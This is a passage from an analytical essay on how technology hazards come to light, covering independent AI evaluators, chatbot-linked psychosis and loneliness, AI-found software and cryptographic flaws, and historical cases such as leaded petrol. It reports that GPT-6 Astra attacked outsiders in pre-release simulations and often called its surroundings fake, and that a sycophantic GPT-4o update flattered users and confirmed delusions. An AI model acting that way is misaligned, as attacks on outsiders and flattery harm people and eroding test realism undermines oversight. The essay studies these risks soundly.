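Much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that make them. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive details.

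METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors move faster.

These terms are still better than the ones the US Bureau of Mines accepted from Ethyl in the 1920s. METR can say that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. But other experts cannot check evidence they have not seen, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

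OpenAI made similar arrangements in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it says each will work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

AISI and Anthropic were more open about the July attack. A few researchers at both organisations could read the unredacted transcripts, and AISI is sharing them with METR for a separate review. Because each organisation published its own analysis, outsiders can see where they agree on the facts and where they differ in interpretation.

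More access will not always make it clear what to do. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large international group of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments may adopt measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for firm evidence.

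Companies face the same dilemma when they decide whether to release a model. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests before its public release, the model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models. But AISI had switched off the model's protective filters, and the model usually said that its surroundings were fake. The result was worrying, but OpenAI could not learn from it how often the model would attack real people once customers were using it.

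## Psychological harm from AI chatbots

Tests before release can show whether a model will attack a computer network. Psychological harm is harder to test for, because it may take weeks of conversation to develop and depends on the user as well as the model. Most of what people know about it has come from users, families and doctors since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The most serious concerns are suicide and psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. People with psychosis may hear voices or have delusions, which are false beliefs they hold despite any evidence against them. A milder and much more common concern is that chatbots make people lonelier.

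### A warning before any cases

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, tried ChatGPT and had a gut feeling that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, which he described in a journal editorial in August 2023. According to PsyPost, he thought it might be disturbing to talk to something that seems alive but is known to be a machine, especially if it agreed with far-fetched ideas. There were no verified cases yet, so he made up examples, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot.

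This early warning came nine months after ChatGPT's release, but there was a good reason to doubt it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century, so a delusion about ChatGPT doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused it. But unlike a satellite, a chatbot can reply to someone who thinks it is watching him, and it may tell him he is right.

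Users and their relatives began writing to Østergaard, and in 2025 newspapers reported several severe cases. In one, ChatGPT appears to have confirmed the paranoid beliefs of a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness, with fatal results. Such stories show that this harm can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, since reporters look for the most extreme cases. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard says he is quite certain that chatbots can cause delusions, but calls his opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tests the idea.

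### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It praised users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

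OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake. During training, a model learns to produce the kinds of answers that score highly. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes the new score weakened the influence of the main one, which had kept flattery in check.

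None of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The answers were bad for people partly because they were so easy to like, so this trial could hardly have caught the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

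By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong, and it began to withdraw the update the next day. It had taken about three days to detect the model's bad behaviour. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not show whether that behaviour had made anyone ill.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first figures for the whole service. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (a state of extreme energy, little sleep and often grandiose ideas). About 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fell into more than one group.

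ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that 0.07 percent of them is 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, had clinicians review them, and looked for matches in real use. It warns that a system sensitive enough to find most of these rare conversations will also flag many harmless ones. Suppose a condition affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also 9,999 who are healthy, so only about 1 percent of the people flagged have the condition. OpenAI did not give error rates for its system, so the true numbers could be much lower. They could also be higher, since many people who are ill never mention it to a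 chatbot.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had made these people ill. Schizophrenia, one of several illnesses that cause psychosis, affects about 1 in 300 people worldwide. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 2.7 million of them would have it anyway. If a fifth of those people wrote something that revealed their symptoms in a given week, they would account for the estimate of 560,000. ChatGPT could also have caused thousands of new cases without making the total look unusual. Weekly figures from before and after each change to the model would be more informative than a single week's estimate.

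OpenAI also reported that its newest model gave the desired reply in 92 percent of a set of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27 percent for the version released that August. The company had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so neither figure describes ordinary use. The scores also measure only the quality of the replies, not whether the users got better.

### What doctors wrote down

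Medical records provide evidence independent of the company. Østergaard's group searched notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark. PsyPost reports that they looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings in more than ten million notes. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

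The number of such notes rose over time. Østergaard told Healthcare in Europe that part of the rise was probably due to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. Experts once gave a similar explanation for the rise in lung cancer, that doctors had simply become better at recognising it. Østergaard also thinks the study missed most cases, because staff often don't ask about chatbots or write down the answer.

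Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at a hospital in Tennessee. Of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, 73 had both a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes from December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers sorted them into three groups:

- 28 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse.
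- 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.
- 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary things, such as finding recipes.

Seventeen of the 28 patients in the first group were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of the illness may be especially vulnerable. But the illness could have come first. People who are starting to have strange experiences often ask a search engine about them, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, and they may now ask a chatbot instead. Doctors may also question a new patient more closely than one they have treated for years.

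The chatbot seemed to have strengthened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. It seemed to have set off psychosis in someone previously healthy in only three.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Most of the cases would probably have come after its release even if GPT-4o had been no worse than earlier models, because about 57 percent of the study period fell after that date and chatbots were much more popular by then. Bergson and colleagues say that their study cannot establish causation.

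Case reports give more detail about the order of events. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a slight fever and had not slept for a week, and either might have contributed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, although drugs had brought on his mania. The chatbot seems to have made things worse in both cases, but no one can say what would have happened without it.

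### Loneliness

Loneliness is common enough to study with surveys and experiments. In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier than the rest.

Lonely people may turn to AI for company, or AI use may make people lonely by taking up time they would have spent with friends. A third factor, such as moving to a new town, could also cause both loneliness and AI use. Gallup's researchers acknowledge that their survey cannot separate these explanations, because it measured loneliness and AI use at the same time. About 93 percent of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI had not replaced human friends for most of them.

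Experiments can settle the direction of the effect, at least over short periods. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026) describes five studies that Julian De Freitas and colleagues published in 2025. Talking to a companion chatbot for about 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube. In the longest study, which 922 people completed, chatbot users were significantly less lonely than the comparison group on four of seven days. The researchers measured loneliness straight after the conversation, so the relief may not have lasted.

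*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a longer trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak to it, and to discuss a certain kind of topic. The type of chatbot changed loneliness by only about 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

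Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But they chose how long to spend, so this finding is a correlation, like Gallup's, although the researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks. The trial had no control group without a chatbot, so the change may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

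Researchers can also learn almost nothing about psychosis from a trial of this size. If 0.07 percent of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, there is about an even chance that a group of 981 would include no one with those signs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that chatbots had doubled the rate, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each of two groups.

The best longer-term evidence comes from Daniel Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Moen reports that people who increased their use of social chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, and that people who felt less connected to others later used chatbots more. Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore increase each other. However, chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection, and the researchers urged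 caution because they had not planned these analyses in advance.

Together, the studies suggest that a chatbot can comfort a lonely person for an evening, but that heavy use over months may do some harm. The evidence for harm is weaker because nobody has randomly assigned people to months of heavy use.

### Who holds the conversations

ChatGPT stores what people say to it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) notes that OpenAI also uses these conversations to train its models by default. AI can search far more of these conversations than any team of doctors could. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used software to examine more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, and found that a small number of users accounted for much of the most emotional use.

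Stored conversations could help with the question that medical records leave open, since they show whether a strange belief appeared before or after the chatbot encouraged it. The April 2025 update was also close to a natural experiment, because hundreds of millions of people received a more flattering model for a few days without asking for it. OpenAI could compare signs of distress before, during and after the update. A few days may be too short for psychosis to develop, but companies change their models often and could give a new version to a random group of users first and follow them for longer.

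Only the company can do this on a large scale. A doctor sees a patient's conversations if the patient or a relative hands them over, as the girl's parents did in London. Bergson and colleagues want studies that include chat logs. Such studies would also need medical records, because the logs do not show a diagnosis, and a user who stops writing may have recovered, gone to hospital or died. Few people would want strangers to read either kind of record, so researchers would need consent and strong privacy protection.

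Because the company controls the evidence, it is also hard to know when it first learned of a danger. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company knew ChatGPT was dangerous and suppressed internal safety warnings. Eight more states sued in October, saying that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into believing its safety testing was adequate, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

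These are allegations, but the lawsuits may bring out internal documents, as those against tobacco companies did. OpenAI's own account of the April update already shows that the company had some earlier knowledge of the hazards. It had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and was researching emotional reliance, but its checks before release included neither.

### Three years and 800 million users

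Whether experts have detected this hazard depends on how one defines it. After the Danish study, Østergaard told Healthcare in Europe that enough was known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. Late 2025, when the study first appeared, is a reasonable detection date for that narrower hazard, though some experts would want stronger proof. Nobody has yet shown how often chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, or whether they raise or lower the number of suicides.

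A lag of three years is much shorter than the 36 years for cigarettes or 56 for leaded petrol, but a short lag no longer means that few people are exposed. Cigarettes and cars spread slowly, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users within three years. Britain had only about 25 million men and boys when Doll and Hill studied smoking there. The harm is not comparable, because each smoker ran a far greater risk than a typical chatbot user does.

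If the number of ChatGPT users grew steadily from zero to 800 million over the three years to the end of 2025, their use totaled about 1.2 billion person-years. A harm that struck one user in 10,000 each year would have affected about 120,000 people by then. A family doctor with 2,000 patients, all ChatGPT users, would have seen about one case every five years.

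## Software flaws found by AI

Nobody knows how many people chatbots have harmed, but software flaws are much easier to count because anyone with a copy of a program can usually check whether a reported flaw is real. They don't have to wait 20 or 50 years for harm to appear. If AI can help people detect hazards faster in any field, it should be able to do so in software.

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, such as read private messages or take over the machine. Researchers and attackers both find one by looking for a situation the programmers failed to allow for, then showing that the program goes wrong in it. The demonstration that convinces a program's maintainers (the people who look after its code) is often most of what an attacker needs. The maintainers then have to write a repair that breaks nothing else and get it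 onto every computer that runs the program, whereas an attacker needs only one computer that lacks the repair.

### A contest with planted flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes how teams built systems that used language models to find and repair flaws without human help. For the final, the organisers hid 70 artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA staff, the systems found 54 of them (77 percent) and repaired 43 (61 percent). The agency's results page gives 86 and 68 percent, apparently because it divides by the final's 63 challenges instead of the 70 flaws. By DARPA's count, the systems in the semifinal a year earlier found 37 percent of the flaws and repaired 25 percent.

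The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 repairs. Maintainers found and repaired one of the 18 at about the same time, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Each successful task cost about $152, and a repair took 45 minutes on average. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total cost of computing and language models at $359,000, excluding the work of building the systems.

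The organisers knew the systems had missed 16 of the planted flaws. With ordinary software, nobody knows how many flaws remain, so finding more of them may mean the code is getting safer or that it was worse than people thought. After the final, DARPA offered the teams $1.4 million in bonuses for work on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

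### Early access for defenders

Google's *A summer of security* describes Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws and found its first one in real software by November 2024. In 2025 Google combined it with information about what hackers were planning to identify a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google Cloud says that only attackers knew of this flaw and were about to use it, but Google stopped them first. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to explain how it had done this, so outsiders can't judge how close the attack was.

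In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave defenders access first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000, 400 of them serious. Mozilla repaired 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

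### From discovery to repair

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, people had dealt with only some of these:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
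| Real, and as serious as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

About nine in ten of the model's findings were real flaws, but more than a third of its findings were either false or less serious than it had estimated. About 175 of the 530 reports had not been checked, because some maintainers asked to see the findings directly.

Many other people send in AI-generated reports without checking them, and a volunteer may need hours to refute a false report that a language model can write in seconds. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, said in July 2025 that only about 5 percent of that year's vulnerability reports had been genuine. In January 2026 he announced that curl would stop paying for reports.

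By convention, people who find a flaw tell the maintainers privately and wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a fix comes out. This gives users time to update before attackers learn of the flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed more time to write fixes. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

Anthropic explained the low number of repairs partly by saying that most of the 90 days remained, which was fair in May. The Cloud Security Alliance records that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings of all severities, of which 97 had confirmed repairs. The explanation no longer held by September, when the security company VulnCheck found only 202 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger and 2,096 reported flaws with no confirmed repair. Anthropic had withdrawn another 245 findings.

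On these counts, maintainers repaired about 30 flaws a month over the summer. At that rate, repairing all 2,096 flaws would take nearly six years. The real number of repairs is probably higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds it odd that so few flaws have been repaired, and objects to Anthropic asking people to trust it without publishing details. He also denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that maintainers have not yet repaired, but this prevents others from checking how serious the flaws are.

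Companies that own their code can repair flaws much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws, without having to persuade a volunteer to look at each one. So the delay in open-source software seems to come more from a shortage of people than from the difficulty of writing repairs.

A software fix protects only the devices that have installed it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that could have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library now has a fix, but devices running the old version remain exposed.

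Users also have less time to update than they used to. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, found that the average time between a patch's release and an attack on the flaw it fixes fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. AI is very unlikely to have been the main cause, because models were not yet much good at writing attacks. But users already had little time to update when the models improved.

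### Old weaknesses in cryptography

A programming mistake usually affects one program, whereas a weakness in an encryption method affects every program that uses it. The RSA method, which dates from 1977, relies on the fact that a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but has great difficulty working out the primes from the result.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by cryptographers, had found two weaknesses in an outdated form of RSA with 1024-bit keys, which are numbers of just over 300 digits. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) describes both. The first concerns digital signatures, which show that a document or software update really comes from its sender. In some situations, a common precaution against forgery protects less than experts had thought. The second reduces the estimated cost of breaking each additional key about thirtyfold for attackers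 who want to break many. Nearly all modern systems use keys of 2048 bits or more, which DeepMind says are still safe.

Some of these results are measurements and others are estimates. The agents repeated a test forgery from another group's study using the equivalent of 391 years of single-core processor time, instead of 1,380. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, attributes this mostly to better code and organisation, not to a new way of breaking RSA. Nobody has yet run the method for breaking many keys. The team did not attack any real systems.

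Human cryptographers had already recognized the danger of these 1024-bit keys, so US standards had long ruled them out for new signatures. The AI agents showed more precisely how weak the old keys are, which matters to anyone who has put off replacing them.

AI helped find a weakness in HAWK, a newer signature scheme, before anyone depended on it. HAWK is a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers powerful enough to break RSA. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens the scheme. Mythos Preview helped find the attack early enough for experts to take it into account.

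Anthropic later reported an attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards that are coming into use. Outside cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that it requires a large quantum computer and far more computation than earlier attacks, which are themselves far from practical. They expect someone to improve the attack, but advise people to keep moving to the new standards. The US standards institute, NIST (2026), also remains confident in the standards.

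In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had independently discovered flaws in some of the older encryption now used on the internet. The flaws lie in the mathematics and "have always existed". The companies told the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public, and Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that British officials agree. Yet both companies, which had been several years away from their own move to post-quantum cryptography, now plan to make it in the first half of 2027.

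In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, Johnson (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the US government has said which standards are affected, or whether the findings break them completely. Most experts therefore cannot check the evidence, so for them this is still an early warning. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for fallout, because publishing the mathematics could help attackers.

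Some of the harm may already be unavoidable, because better encryption will not protect messages that someone has already copied. In the advisory that Tsai quotes, the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later.

The cryptographer Matthew Green is more optimistic. In a July passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because experts are still considering many replacements for the old ones. His argument is strongest for codes that nobody uses yet.

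### New flaws and new attacks

AI also creates flaws when people use it to write programs. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks and found a security flaw in 45 percent of the results. Newer and larger models wrote code that worked better but was no more secure.

Veracode's 45 percent figure can't be applied to AI-written programs in general, because the company, which sells tools for finding such flaws, chose tasks in which a programmer could easily make a known kind of mistake. It did not give human programmers the same tasks, and models have improved a good deal since. But even if AI makes no more mistakes per line than people do, it will add flaws faster if it helps people write much more code.

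Attackers use AI too. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports that Google's security analysts had found an attack that someone developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw. North Korean and Chinese state hackers were also experimenting with AI. John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, thinks there are probably many more cases that nobody has traced. Counts of flaws found with AI are lopsided because defenders announce the flaws they find, while attackers keep theirs secret as long as they can.

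### Who gains in the long run

Optimists can argue that a program contains a limited number of flaws and that each repair removes one permanently. Maintainers can also scan new code for flaws before release, so attackers never get a chance to use them. If AI can write and test the repairs as well, there may eventually be few serious flaws left for defenders to find.

This works only if defenders repair the flaws that attackers would have found. One can estimate how likely that is by letting two teams search the same program independently:

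total flaws ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

Suppose two teams search the same program, and one finds 100 flaws and the other 80. If both found the same 40, the program has about 200 flaws, and the teams have together found 140 of them. If they have only 2 in common, the program has about 4,000, and repairing the 178 they found would hardly hinder an attacker. The estimate is likely to be too low if both teams use similar models, which tend to find the same easy flaws.

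There are some signs of overlap. Attackers already knew about the SQLite flaw, and Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in current cryptography. But a few cases can't show how common overlap is.

Early access helps defenders only until attackers have comparable models. In May, Anthropic expected that many companies would soon build models as capable as Mythos Preview, and said that no company yet had strong enough safeguards against misuse. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated attacks that AISI was using at the time. By November, two OpenAI models had completed a harder one. Developers can filter what people do with a model on their own servers, but once they release a model for anyone to download, they cannot control its use or take it back.

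Resources are also unequal. The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world, while volunteers maintain much of the code that everyone else depends on. A small hospital may have nobody to test and install updates, and manufacturers may no longer supply them for its oldest equipment. A newly discovered flaw in such a machine mainly helps attackers until the hospital disconnects or replaces the machine.

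## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Software is unusual because people can use computers to find flaws in computer programs. In most of the other cases, knowledge of a hazard came from outside the technology that caused it.

| Hazard | Wide use | First early warning | Detection | Effective action | What detected it | Did the technology supply the means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
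| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1987 | 1987–96 | Laboratory chemistry, ozone records, research aircraft | No |
| Cigarettes | About 1918 | 1912 | 1954 | 1980s | Death certificates, surveys of patients and doctors | No |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1979 | 1975–2021 | Children's teeth and IQ tests | No |
| Carbon dioxide | About 1850 | 1956 | 1979 | Partial so far | Physics, computer models, air measurements | No |
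| Ignition of the air | 1945 (first test) | 1942 (in secret) | Not real | None needed | Calculation | Yes |
| Fallout | Early 1950s | Mid-1950s | About 1961 | 1963 | Strontium in children's teeth | Partly |
| Nuclear winter | 1950s (large arsenals) | 1982 | Severity disputed | None aimed at it | Climate models, planetary science | No |
| AI agents attacking outsiders | Early 2025 | By 2023 | Summer 2026 | Too early to say | Network monitoring, saved transcripts, simulations | Mostly |
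| Chatbots worsening psychosis | Late 2022 | 2023 | Late 2025 | Too early to say | Hospital notes | No |

The table has no row for software flaws because there are thousands of them, each with its own dates. Some of the table's dates are debatable, especially those for action. The action date for cigarettes comes from the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, which reports that governments took until the 1980s to apply what scientists had begun to learn about smoking in the 1940s.

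People had warned about cigarettes, leaded petrol and AI agents before they came into wide use, and the warnings did little to slow their spread. Detecting a hazard did not reliably lead to action either. Oil companies began to remove lead from petrol before Needleman published his study, whereas most carbon dioxide emissions have come since the Charney report.

### Where the knowledge came from

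Scientists often made the decisive discovery while they were working on something else. Patterson was dating meteorites, and weapons engineers produced the infrared data that revived the theory of global warming. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the conclusion of a 2001 report on 14 hazards, calls the discovery of the ozone hole essentially accidental and "hardly a reassuring reflection on the status of deliberate monitoring".

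Doll and Hill, by contrast, set out to learn why so many people were dying of lung cancer, and Needleman set out to study a known poison. With CFCs there was no disease to explain and no known poison to study, so chance played a larger part.

Sometimes knowledge of the hazard existed but had little influence on the decision. MTBE, a petrol additive that seemed an easy replacement for lead, lasts a long time in groundwater and makes it taste and smell unpleasant. According to the European Environment Agency, the decision to use it was based on studies of engines, combustion and air pollution. The decision-makers largely disregarded the available information about its effects on water and underestimated how much petrol would leak from storage tanks.

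Long records helped in nearly every case, from British death certificates to ozone readings in Antarctica. Such records need organisation more than advanced technology. Between 1898 and the 1920s, people warned about asbestos and recommended studies of deaths among workers. The methods of the day were good enough for such studies, but nobody monitored the workers systematically.

Britain did little better with BSE, or mad cow disease, which scientists identified in 1986. The government kept citing a lack of evidence on questions nobody was investigating. Research on whether cows pass the disease to their calves began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they do. Nobody surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle entered the food supply. These two cases are good reasons to doubt the optimists' assumption that someone in a powerful society will usually look for side effects.

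### Who held the evidence

Companies and governments that gained from a technology often controlled the evidence about it. The lead industry paid for nearly all research on leaded petrol, the American weapons programme kept its fallout data secret, and only OpenAI can search ChatGPT's conversations on a large scale. Twenty-six American academics complained in 2009 that they could not study genetically modified seeds properly because the companies that owned them restricted access. Access has since improved somewhat.

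Outsiders did better when they could collect the evidence themselves. Exxon had no control over Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide in Hawaii, and parents could mail their children's baby teeth to researchers in St. Louis for testing.

Funding also affects what independent scientists study. The European Environment Agency reports that over two decades the EU budgeted €28.5 billion for public research on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and spent about 3 percent of it, or some €850 million, on possible hazards. A small share may be reasonable, because making a product work can cost far more than testing its safety. But the figure is not evidence that people learn about hazards automatically as they learn to make things.

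### How much time people had

The harm from CFCs, lead and carbon dioxide built up over decades, which gave people time to learn about it but also made it harder to notice.

Detection is much quicker if the injury is rare and distinctive. The European Environment Agency describes three hazards for which between four and seven cases were enough to bring prompt action:

- DES, a drug for pregnant women, caused a very rare cancer in some of their daughters.
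- Vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics, caused a very rare cancer in factory workers.
- DBCP, a pesticide, reduced men's sperm counts, and the victims themselves noticed the problem.

Doctors needed few patients to recognise these hazards, but DES still had a long latency because the daughters had to grow up first.

Late detection does the most damage when people cannot undo the harm. If a substance stays in the environment for an average of τ years, the share that remains *t* years after emissions stop is

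e^(−t/τ)

Five years after release, less than 1 percent of a substance with an average lifetime of one year is left, compared with 95 percent of a substance with an average lifetime of 100 years. Chemists can often estimate a substance's lifetime before anyone knows whether it does harm. *Twelve late lessons* argues that the persistence of CFCs, and of PCBs, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, was itself a warning. A rule against releasing persistent substances would have limited the damage from discovering the threat to the ozone layer late, although it would not have helped anyone discover that threat.

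### Whether famous cases mislead

These cases are not a random sample. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) explains that the editors and their advisers selected the topics. Most of the 34 case studies in that report and its predecessor describe warnings that people ignored, and only five describe precautionary action. This selection is sensible for learning from failures, but it can't show how often warnings fail. People who study a known hazard also look for the early warnings that proved right, and have little reason to look for equally confident ones that proved wrong.

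Famous cases probably make detection look slower than it usually is, since few people remember a hazard that scientists caught within months. Medicine has a more complete list. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, textbooks and journals for medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of side effects. Nearly all the withdrawals took place between 1953 and 2013. The median time from launch to the first published report of harm was 8 years, or 4 years for drugs launched after 1960.

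These delays are far shorter than those for cigarettes or leaded petrol, but hazards are easier to detect in medicine because doctors know which drugs a patient takes and expect side effects. A first report is also closer to an early warning than to a detection. Even so, the first published report took at least five years to appear for 31 percent of the drugs launched after 1960.

Reports of harm came sooner for newer drugs, but this is weaker support for the middle claim than it seems, because Onakpoya and colleagues could include only drugs that had already left the market. A drug launched in 2003 could be on the list only if its harm came to light within about ten years, while one launched in 1953 had sixty. Newer drugs would therefore show shorter delays even if detection had not improved.

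Among drugs launched after 1960, the time from the first report to the first withdrawal had a median of three years and did not consistently shorten, even though the same bias should have made regulators look faster too. When reports came sooner, withdrawals did not follow them any faster. Countries also differed greatly. Of the 462 products, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 were withdrawn in just one country, and African countries withdrew the fewest. Regulators everywhere can read the same journals, so these differences probably have more to do with action than with detection.

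The AI cases in the table, like the newer drugs, are too recent to include hazards that take decades to detect. Suppose a new technology has 40 hazards and people detect one each year. After four years, the average lag for the known hazards is 2.5 years, but the average for all 40 is 20.5 years. ChatGPT is only four years old, so every chatbot hazard detected so far must have a short lag.

### Hazards that nobody survives

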